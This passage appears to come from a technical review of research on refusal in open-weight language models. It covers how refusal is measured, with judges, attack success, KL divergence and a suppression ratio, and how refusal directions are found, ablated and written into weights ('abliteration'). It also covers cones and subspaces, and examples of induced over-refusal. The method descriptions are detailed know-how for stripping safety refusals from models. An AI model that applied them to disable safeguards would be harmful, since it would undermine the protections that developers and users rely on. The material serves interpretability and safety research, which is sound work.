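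The check on XSTest was also easier because the kappas cover only the 401 replies, out of 450, on which three of its authors agreed. WildGuard matched the human label on 96.3% of those 401 replies and the majority label on 89.5% of all 450. The annotators disagreed about one reply to a question about getting rid of bed bugs, in which the model says that as an AI it can't give specific pest-control advice and then offers general information. WildGuard called this a refusal. No detector can do much better on such replies until researchers decide how to count partial answers.

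For refusal suppression, the greater difficulty is that nobody has validated WildGuard against human labels on edited models. Young found that the kappa between phrase matching and WildGuard fell from 0.73 on original models to 0.40 on edited ones. Raw agreement, calculated from the counts, also fell from about 92% to 72%, so the drop in kappa isn't simply the result of one label becoming rare. WildGuard and a second language-model judge, Qwen3Guard, still agreed on the edited models with a kappa of 0.82. The most likely explanation is that editing reduces the accuracy of phrase matching more than that of the judges, but only human labels could confirm this.

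The judges may also be unreliable. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their verdicts. An edited model that apologises and then helps would produce this kind of reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* audited judges of harmfulness against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that they often performed close to chance when the model, the attack and the type of request differed from those in earlier validation. The audit concerned adversarial attacks, so it doesn't give an error rate for edited models, but it does show that high agreement on one set of replies may not carry over to another.

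### Refusal, compliance and competence

Many studies report an attack success rate, which some calculate as 100% minus the refusal rate. In one experiment by Maskey and colleagues, refusal of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, so attack success rose from 32% to 80%. Every reply that wasn't a refusal counted as a success, including any that were evasive, incoherent or wrong.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* identifies this as the main fault in earlier automated evaluation, which rated jailbreaks as far more effective than human judges did. The paper's own evaluator scores both willingness and capability. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints its instructions, under which a judge decides whether the model explicitly refused, then rates how convincing and how specific the response was, each from 1 to 5. A vague reply can therefore score 1 for specificity even if it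 never refuses. When unsure, the judge should give the higher score.

Among the larger edited models' replies that WildGuard did not class as refusals, Young found that the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% harmful. The other quarter neither refused nor, by that classifier's standard, gave harmful help. Across all 42 edited models, about two-thirds of the non-refusals were cut off by the length limit, so the judges scored incomplete answers.

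A model can comply with a request and still do the task badly. *Ablating Safety* (Isaac David and Arthur Gervais, 2026), cited by Young, measured both compliance and ability. Removing one direction from a model raised its rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. *Willing but Unable* (Cristina Carleo and colleagues, 2026), also cited by Young, similarly found that edited coding models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their success rate depended on model size.

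Competence on harmful tasks is hard to measure because the evaluator may not know the right answer, and a wrong answer can look convincing and specific. *The Jailbreak Tax* avoids this problem by using models that refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can mark the answers. Young reports that accuracy fell by up to 92% under some jailbreaks. The loss varied with the method, so the result doesn't mean that every way of lowering refusal damages a model.

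### Capability tests and KL divergence

To check for side effects, researchers compare the original and edited models on tasks unrelated to refusal. Young used five standard tests: MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning, GSM8K for school mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming. The average change across the five tests ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9 among the 42 edited models. Differences of one or two points on a single test are small enough to be random variation.

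Capability tests only detect damage to the skills they cover. KL divergence is a more general measure of how far an edit has moved a model's predictions. For a given prompt, let *P*(*v*) be the probability that the original model assigns to token *v* as the next token, and let *Q*(*v*) be the edited model's probability for the same token. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

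where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a reply to a harmless question can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The original model gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the edited model gives 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 nats. If the edited model gave 0.7 and 0.3 instead, the divergence would be about 0.116 nats. Young accepted only edits whose average divergence on harmless prompts was at most 0.1, so an edit averaging 0.037 would pass and one averaging 0.116 would fail.

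That limit applied only to the first token of the reply. This is cheap to compute, but an edited model can begin an answer normally and then go wrong. Young therefore also measured divergence over whole replies. The original model first writes an answer *y* of *n* tokens to a prompt *x*. Both models then score each token of that answer, given the tokens before it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log M(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log M'(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

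The results for the 42 edited models ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 nats per token. At 0.279, a typical token of the original answer is about three-quarters as probable as it was before the edit.

Whole-reply divergence predicts capability loss better than first-token divergence does. Across 56 edited models, capability change had a moderate correlation with whole-reply divergence (−0.48) but almost none with first-token divergence (−0.03). One edited model lost 53 points on HumanEval while staying under the first-token limit. Low first-token divergence is therefore weak evidence that an edit left a model's capabilities intact.

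The choice of prompts also affects KL divergence. A successful edit must produce a large value on requests that it is meant to make the model answer. Harmless prompts can also raise the value if the original model wrongly refuses some of them, because correcting those refusals counts as divergence even though it is an improvement.

### The suppression ratio and a worked example

An edit meant to reduce over-refusal should leave refusals of harmful requests alone. Maskey and colleagues summarise how well it does so with a suppression ratio. In the notation of the earlier definition, with *O* for a set of harmless prompts and *H* for a set of harmful ones,

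$$\rho=\frac{\Delta_O}{\Delta_H}$$

This ratio is the fall in over-refusal divided by the fall in refusal of harmful requests. A value above 1 means over-refusal fell by more percentage points.

Take a made-up model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 12 of 100 harmless ones. Two engineers edit separate copies of it.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Suppression ratio |
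|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 12 | – |
| Edit A | 10 | 1 | 11/85 ≈ 0.13 |
| Edit B | 90 | 3 | 9/5 = 1.8 |

Edit A nearly eliminates every kind of refusal. Edit B removes 9 of the 12 mistaken refusals, but also 5 of the 95 justified ones.

A single refusal rate would not show this difference. Over all 200 requests, refusal falls from 53.5% to 5.5% under edit A and to 46.5% under edit B, so B looks like a weaker version of A. Measuring only harmless requests makes A look slightly better at correcting over-refusal, since it leaves one over-refusal and B leaves three, but misses the 85 harmful requests that the model no longer refuses under A. Measuring only harmful requests makes B seem to do very little, even though it removed three-quarters of the over-refusals.

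The ratio should be interpreted alongside the original model's refusal rates. Removing every refusal from the made-up model would give 12/95, or about 0.13, so edit A is hardly more selective than that. In the main comparison by Maskey and colleagues, the original model refused 55% of the harmless requests and 65% of the harmful ones, so removing every refusal would have given 0.85. Their two methods scored 0.67 and 1.57. A ratio of 0.67 is therefore worse than removing every refusal in their test, but it would be much better than doing so in the made-up model.

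The ratio is also unreliable when harmful refusals barely change. It is undefined if they don't fall at all, which is the ideal outcome, and negative if they rise while over-refusal falls. Small differences in the counts can change it substantially. If edit B had left 92 harmful refusals instead of 90, its ratio would have been 3.0 instead of 1.8, so a ratio based on 100 prompts should be reported with the underlying counts.

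## Removing the refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing one component from a chat model's activations stops most of its refusals of harmful requests. They tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Much of the later work on refusal suppression repeats, corrects or disputes this experiment.

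The researchers first looked for the individual neurons and attention heads that produce refusal, but found only a rough outline. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post that previewed the paper, describes the simpler hypothesis they turned to next. Many different harmful requests might produce the same intermediate feature in the residual stream, and the model would refuse whenever that feature was present. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

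### Finding the direction

The method starts with two sets of instructions. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful ones from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. They ran the model on each instruction and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the request and the reply. With *H* for the harmful set, *O* for the harmless set and *x*(*p*) for the activation that instruction *p* produces at a given layer and token position, the difference-in-means vector is

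$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H}x(p)-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{q\in O}x(q)$$

Averaging mostly cancels the differences in subject, length and style between individual instructions, leaving whatever consistently separates the two sets. Dividing *r* by its length gives $\hat r$, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

Each combination of layer and position yields its own candidate. For the post, Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that most reduced refusal on a separate set of harmful instructions. For the paper, they also rejected candidates that failed to induce refusal or that changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions too much. The paper's success at inducing refusal is therefore partly due to this selection, although the post had already shown that a direction chosen only for removing refusal could also induce it.

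The two sets differ in whether the instructions are harmful, not in whether the model refused them. The vector might therefore represent harm or danger, and Arditi and colleagues say they call it a refusal direction only for convenience.

### Removing and adding a component

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along $\hat r$:

$$x'=x-\hat r(\hat r\cdot x)$$

The dot product $\hat r\cdot x$ measures how far *x* extends along $\hat r$. For example, if an activation has two entries, *x* = (2, 1), and the direction is $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the component along the direction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Ablation subtracts this component and leaves everything perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged. The result is *x*′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with $\hat r$ is zero.

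Arditi and colleagues apply ablation at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the component back. To induce refusal, they add *r* at every token, but only at the layer where they found it. Suppose harmless activations in the example average (0.5, 0.25) and harmful ones average (2, 2.25). Then *r* is (1.5, 2), and adding it moves the harmless average to the harmful average.

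### Why the choice of zero matters

Ablation sets the component along $\hat r$ to zero, which makes sense only if zero means that the feature is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that it usually doesn't, because typical activations often lie far from the zero vector. They take the average harmless activation, $\mu_O$, as the reference point instead:

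$$x'=x-\hat r(\hat r\cdot x)+\hat r(\hat r\cdot\mu_O)$$

The last term adds back the average component of harmless requests along $\hat r$. In the example, the harmless average (0.5, 0.25) has a component of 0.5 along $\hat r$, so the corrected result is (0.8, −0.6) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, −0.2).

The correction is small here because 0.5 is close to zero. But suppose harmless activations averaged 40 along the direction and harmful ones 42.5. The difference in means would be the same, yet ablation would move a typical harmful activation by 42.5, when a move of 2.5 would have brought it to the harmless average. The later layers would then receive values far outside their usual range.

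Something similar seems to happen in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries information in a running state instead of using attention. Plain ablation made it produce strings of stray numbers and symbols, while the corrected edit gave fluent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

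The correction also makes addition more predictable. Adding *r* takes the activation (2, 1) from 2 to 4.5 along $\hat r$, past the harmful average of 3, but takes a typical harmless activation from 0.5 to 3. Marshall and colleagues first set every activation to the harmless level, so that adding *r* takes them all to 3. They tested this on ten open-weight models, using Llama 3 70B to judge refusals, and found that it gave more consistent control than addition alone. Control was still incomplete, and a more thorough method of erasing the feature often made control worse. *COSMIC* (2025), a later paper on finding refusal directions, treats plain ablation and addition as special cases of the corrected edit.

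### The two results

Arditi and colleagues tested removal on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, covering ten categories of harm. They scored each reply by searching for refusal phrases and, separately, by using Llama Guard 2 to check whether the content was unsafe. The second score helps avoid mistaking broken output for compliance. Ablation greatly reduced refusals in all 13 models and made unsafe answers much more common.

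The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models refused instructions that they would normally follow. When asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B replied that providing such a list would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

Any large disturbance to a model might weaken refusal, so experiments that remove the refusal direction need a control. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* reports a control that removes randomly chosen directions instead. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rate. In the much smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, removing random directions raised attack success from 0.22 to 0.45, while removing the difference-in-means direction raised it to 0.80. Part of the effect in very small models may therefore come from general disruption.

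Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, repeated the experiment in both directions on three newer models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 families. To undo refusal, they subtracted the vector instead of projecting it out. They then traced how the vector affects the reply and found that about 10% of the connections between a model's components were enough to reproduce 85% of its effect. Attention computes scores that determine which earlier tokens to draw on, and values that determine what to take from them. When they held all the scores at their original levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. The vector therefore works mainly by changing what attention takes from tokens, and hardly at all by changing which tokens it draws on.

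### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

The model rarely refuses harmful requests once the direction is removed, which is evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests too, so there is also evidence that it is sufficient. These are causal claims, which makes them stronger than the observation that refused and answered requests have different activations. They apply to the models, prompts and points of intervention that the researchers tested.

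Neither necessity nor sufficiency fully explains how a model refuses. A lamp needs its fuse to work, but the fuse doesn't produce the light. Arditi and colleagues say they do not fully understand how a model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. Sufficiency also depends on those later layers working normally, and it doesn't rule out other routes to refusal.

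The direction derived from safety refusals is necessary mainly for refusals of that kind. When Joad and colleagues removed it, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that they decline for other reasons, such as missing information or a task they can't perform. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all these refusals lowered refusal across the categories. Some researchers now describe refusal with several directions instead of one.

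### Making the removal permanent

Ablating the refusal direction while the model runs requires special software that modifies the activations at every step. Arditi and colleagues showed that the same change can be made in the weights. Each attention step and each MLP ends by multiplying a vector by a weight matrix and adding the product to the residual stream. Projecting out $\hat r$ is also a matrix multiplication, so the two matrices can be combined into one that replaces the original weights.

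After this edit, no layer can write anything along $\hat r$. The table that gives each token its initial vector needs the same change, because otherwise the component would be present from the start. The edited model gives the same output as the original with ablation running, but needs no special software, and anyone can copy it like any other model. This edit is the basic form of abliteration, the method used to make many of the "uncensored" models now in circulation. It can't be reversed from the new weights alone, since projection discards what it removes.

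### The system prompt in Llama 2

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited weights on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. For Llama 2, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer depended heavily on whether that prompt was included.

| Edited model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
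| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to roughly 75% to 84% of requests with or without the default system prompt. Llama 2 probably differed because its default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful and unethical content, whereas Qwen's is a short line about being a helpful assistant. Removing the direction apparently leaves Llama 2 largely able to follow an explicit instruction not to help. The direction was therefore close to necessary for refusal in Llama 2 only when no such instruction was present. The system prompt offers little practical protection, because anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

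### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests on the edited models. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores for knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K) changed by no more than 1.5 points. But all five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a truthful reply can resemble a refusal to go along with the question. The drop may therefore partly reflect the intended change, so it isn't clear evidence that the models lost knowledge.

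*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports similar MMLU results for six newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction changed the score by less than a point in five of them. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, but scored 74.8% when researchers removed a random direction instead.

Scores on mathematics are less stable. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) compared four removal tools and found changes on GSM8K ranging from a gain of 1.51 points to a loss of 18.81. Both extremes came from the same model, Yi-1.5-9B, edited with different tools. The paper suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some representations, but since one tool did not lower this model's score, the editing method must account for much of the loss.

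Removing the refusal direction works less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models that answer immediately, and it reduces general ability more. Yamaguchi and colleagues derived a direction for each of four reasoning models by contrasting activations on prompts the model refused with activations on prompts it answered, averaged over either the end of the prompt or the whole chain of thought. Ablating the direction made all four models comply with more harmful requests, but it also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. A single direction seems harder to separate from general ability when the model reasons at length before it replies.

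Standard tests can also miss changes in judgement. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their abliterated versions predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall over the following week. The experiment covered 18 weeks and 21,600 predictions. The original models never refused the task, yet the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3, and were no better at forecasting. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, their stated confidence fell by only 0.008 for Gemma but rose by 0.109 for Qwen.

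Fafuła preregistered the prediction about optimism, but the findings about wording and confidence are exploratory. Fafuła compared each edited model only with its original, and not with a version that had lost a random direction, so the study can't show whether the optimism comes from removing refusal in particular or from any edit of similar size. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt in an early run, so Fafuła discarded those results and collected them again. Other researchers who compare downloaded models could easily miss such a fault and attribute its effects to the edit.

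### Removal and addition compared

The two original results suggest that the direction works like a switch, turning refusal off when removed and on when added. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two operations mirror each other. They gave models questions with two possible answers, A and B. One version of each prompt asked for the answer, and the other told the model to withhold it and refuse. Both versions had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could use activation patching, which here meant copying activations from a run that answered into the matching run that refused, and vice versa.

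In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the final token's activation from the answering run into the refusing run produced the correct answer every time. Copying in the reverse direction cut the rate of correct answers to between 0% and 50%, depending on the layer, and produced no explicit refusals. Copying the last three tokens' activations in that direction produced refusals in 84% of cases, but adding a fourth token restored the answers. When a prompt demanding the wrong answer replaced the one demanding a refusal, copying a single token's activation worked equally well in both directions. The asymmetry therefore isn't a general result of overriding one instruction with another.

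Liu and colleagues then took the difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it answered, and averaged it over 256 pairs of prompts. This gave a single direction, much like a difference in means. They removed this direction from runs where the model refused and added it to runs where the model answered.

| Model | Refusals left after removal | Correct answers after removal | Result of addition |
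|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | Answers stop easily, refusals need a much stronger push |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 100% | Refusals at one of the layers tested |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 50% | Refusals at one of the layers tested |
| Gemma 4 (two sizes) | 0% | 100% | No coherent refusals |
| Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | 100% | 0% | No effect |

In five of the seven models, removing the direction ended the refusals, but adding it was unreliable or failed. Stopping a model from answering was easier than making it write a refusal. In the two larger Qwen models, neither operation had any effect, even though most of the difference between refusing and answering activations lay along one direction. A direction can therefore clearly separate refusing from answering even when removing or adding it does not change the model's behavior.

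Unlike the refusals that Arditi and colleagues studied, these were responses to harmless questions, which the models refused because the prompt told them to. The direction came from that instruction rather than from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so its failure in Qwen2.5-14B doesn't show that a direction derived from harmful requests would fail there. Liu and colleagues also developed their procedure on Qwen2.5-7B, and it may work less well on other models. In the 32B model, for example, patching seemed to have no effect until they tried deeper layers.

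They did test harmful requests, using 66 cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 40 of them requests for speeches. Patching towards an answer produced harmful content in about 60% of cases at all three layers tested. Patching towards refusal worked in 45% of cases at the earliest layer and almost never at the other two. This supports the asymmetry outside the two-option format, but the test involved patching, not removing or adding a direction.

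The original claim about removing the direction holds up well against this evidence, but the claim about adding it should be read more narrowly. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the direction, and Cheng and colleagues did the same in newer models, so adding it can be enough to cause refusal. But the original experiment removed the direction at every layer and added it at only one, so it didn't compare matched operations. It also added the direction at every token, which fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that refusal requires changes at several positions. Together, the removal and addition results show that one direction can increase or decrease refusal in many models, but not that refusal is a switch or that adding the direction reverses the effect of removing it.

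## Whether refusal lies along one direction or many

Since Arditi and colleagues published their refusal direction, other researchers have found more directions. Researchers now describe refusal as a single direction, a cone, a subspace or a curved surface. They disagree partly because they are counting different things.

### Three counts

A direction correlates with refusal if refused and answered requests differ along it. Many directions are bound to do so, because refused requests also tend to differ from answered ones in topic, tone and framing. Young cites an analysis of Llama-3-8B that found one dominant direction governing refusal and smaller perpendicular ones, such as one for role-play, that only modified it.

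A direction controls refusal if adding or removing it changes how often the model refuses. Several directions can each do this alone.

The hardest number to establish is how many directions a researcher must remove to abolish refusal. In the notation of the earlier definition, let $M_V$ be the model with a subspace *V* removed from its activations. The number is then

$$n^*=\min\Big\{\dim V:\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}R_{M_V}(x)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ D_K\le\delta\Big\}$$

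where ε is a refusal rate low enough to count as none and δ is the most change allowed in other behaviour. One direction that works proves that $n^*$ is 1. To prove that it is larger, a researcher would have to rule out every single direction. Experiments can only show that the best one found by a particular search was not good enough.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent to meet two conditions. Adding more of it must steadily make refusal more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests while barely changing its answers to harmless ones. Across seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ablating these directions caused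 a drop in TruthfulQA score that was, on average, about 40% smaller than the drop from ablating the difference-in-means direction.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone of dimension *N* is the set

$$\mathcal{R}_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i\ :\ \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. In two dimensions, this is every arrow that points between $b_1$ and $b_2$. The coefficients cannot be negative, because pointing backwards along one of the vectors could work against refusal.

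Wollschläger and colleagues tested a cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and ablating each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions became less effective as the dimension rose, and in Gemma 2 2B performance dropped beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones, possibly because their activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one) and so have more room for perpendicular directions.

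The cones show that infinitely many directions can control refusal, but not that a researcher must remove more than one to suppress it. Each test removed a single direction, so the successful tests are evidence that removing one can be enough.

Perpendicular directions can also affect the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of a perpendicular pair, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer *l*,

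$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\mu},\lambda\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda},\mu\big)$$

where $x_{-\mu}$ is the activation when μ has been ablated. They found several such directions and, in Gemma 2 2B, removed them together. Attack success rose with each one and overtook the difference-in-means direction at four. By contrast, removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers brought no improvement. This is good evidence that refusal has separable parts. But it took four independent directions to beat one ordinary direction, which suggests that the ordinary one already covers several of those parts.

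### Self-organising maps

Piras and colleagues argue that requiring directions to be perpendicular is a mistake. In their view, activations on harmful prompts spread over a curved region, and a set of similar directions covers it better. They find these directions with a self-organising map, a grid of points that move towards the data until they are spread across it. For each activation, the nearest point moves part of the way towards it and pulls its neighbours on the grid along. If the map has only one point *w*, each step is

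$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_t\,(x_t-w_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the activation drawn at step *t* and $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the distance that *w* moves. Suppose the data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the fractions are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Then *w* moves to 2, then 3, then 5, which is the mean. Piras and colleagues prove that with a small fixed fraction, *w* also settles close to the mean. Subtracting the harmless mean from *w* gives the difference-in-means vector, so the ordinary refusal direction is the one-point case of their method. This proof relates two calculations and would hold however a model represented refusal.

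In their experiment, they trained a map of 16 points on activations from 4,000 harmful prompts, subtracted the harmless mean from each point, and searched for the best set of two to seven directions to remove. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer in six of their eight models. The middle column gives results for the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

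| Model | Difference in means | One optimised direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 1 | 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 32 | 88 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 92 | 96 |
| Qwen 14B | 75 | 46 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88 | 89 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78 | 76 | 96 |

Several directions did better than one in every model, but in Gemma 2 9B a better single direction removed most of the difference, so the main problem there was a poor estimate of the direction. The search also gave the larger sets an advantage, because it tried up to 512 combinations and kept the one a judge model scored best on validation prompts, whereas the difference-in-means direction came from a simple choice of layer. The single-direction result for Llama 2 7B is also uncertain, because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported.

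### The larger Qwen3 models

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, published in July 2026, provides the strongest evidence that removing one direction may not be enough to suppress refusal. Its method trains a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts, then takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table shows attack success after the researcher removed one, three or five of these directions from Qwen3 reasoning models, alongside the result for difference-in-means.

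| Model | Difference in means | One direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

No method found a single direction that worked well in the two larger models. In the 8B model, the best single direction, found by the cone method, reached 0.23. In the 14B model, even five directions reached only 0.19, so the experiment does not show that refusal there occupies a few more dimensions. It may not lie in a small subspace at all. Most of the extra directions also failed to control refusal. In the 8B model, adding the main direction caused refusals, adding the second caused some refusals before the output turned to nonsense, and adding the third to fifth had little or no effect.

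In this study, Young paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, such as stealing card details and securing them, with the pairs spread over four languages. Young cites work in which topic-matched harmless prompts yielded no functional refusal direction, so the pairing may have weakened the estimates. The pairing can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompts produced effective directions in the smaller models. Young also compressed the models to 4 bits per weight and scored replies with two judge models that agreed 84% of the time.

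### Steering dimensionality

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, make the case for one direction. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably controls it. Let *S*(*k*) be the success rate of steering with a *k*-dimensional subspace. The dimensionality is *t* if

$$S(k+1)\ge S(k)\ \text{ for } k<t,\qquad S(k)\approx S(t)\ \text{ for } k\ge t$$

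The score must rise or hold steady up to *t* dimensions and then level off, both when the subspace is added to induce refusal and when it is ablated to suppress it. Incoherent replies count as failures.

They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For safety refusals, they contrasted harmful with harmless prompts. For what they call refusal in general contexts, they told a model either to refuse or to answer the same harmless questions, and contrasted the finished responses. They tested addition on 50 harmless questions and ablation on 50 prompts in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

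A single direction was enough for safety refusals. It induced refusal about as well as larger subspaces did, and removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests even when the model had been told to refuse them. More than one direction worked, since all three methods of computing it succeeded in Qwen and two succeeded in Llama. Principal component analysis, which failed in Llama, begins by discarding the average difference between the two sets of prompts, which the difference-in-means method uses. These results are compatible with the concept cones, since many directions may each be sufficient.

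Ablating even five dimensions had little effect on general refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it altered refusal but made the replies less coherent. Ablating the subspace for safety refusals did little to suppress general refusals either.

This negative result may depend on how Wang and colleagues found the directions. Liu and colleagues had completely removed instructed refusals from the same Llama model with one direction, which they found by contrasting pairs of prompts. Wang and colleagues instead contrasted finished responses, whose activations may reflect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Liu and colleagues also used a much narrower task, with only two possible answers. With a different method, fewer than the five dimensions Wang and colleagues used might be enough.

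### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared a wider range of refusals, using 11 categories from four benchmarks. Six categories concern safety or policy, two concern things the model cannot do, two concern incomplete or unanswerable requests, and one concerns over-refusal. For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

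In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the refusal directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were close, at 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, at 0.13. Fresh samples from one category gave directions with similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences. The categories formed two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for requests that lacked information or that the model could not fulfil.

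A similarity of 0.5 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured activations at a template token just before the reply in four other models and found only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions of variation. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions in three of those models reached similarities of 0.41 to 0.51 about one time in twenty. Interventions are a better test of what the categories have in common.

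When Joad and colleagues added the directions to Gemma at full strength, all 11 made it refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. A strong enough push makes the model refuse everything, so that agreement isn't very informative. At one intermediate strength, the direction for professional advice made Gemma refuse 82% of harmless requests, while the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it refuse 38%. At strengths that made Gemma refuse 65% to 71% of harmless requests, six of the directions made it refuse 95% to 100% of harmful ones. The directions differed in how strongly they increased refusal, but none was much better at separating harmful from harmless requests. The one clear exception was in Qwen, where the direction for incomplete requests barely changed refusal.

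Ablation had less uniform effects. Removing a safety direction left roughly 30% to 50% of non-safety refusals in place, but for incomplete requests the rate was 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues had chosen these prompts because Gemma refused them, so only the Gemma figures measure a change from before to after ablation.

The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the category. In Gemma, removing any one category's direction made the model answer at most 14% of the harmful prompts it had refused. The figure was 2% for the general safety direction, computed from WildGuard's prompts, but 76% for a direction computed from a different selection of WildGuard's prompts. Directions computed from a mix of all 11 categories averaged 46% over five random selections of prompts. In Qwen, mixed directions gave between 17% and 64%, depending on the prompts drawn.

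### One control, several styles

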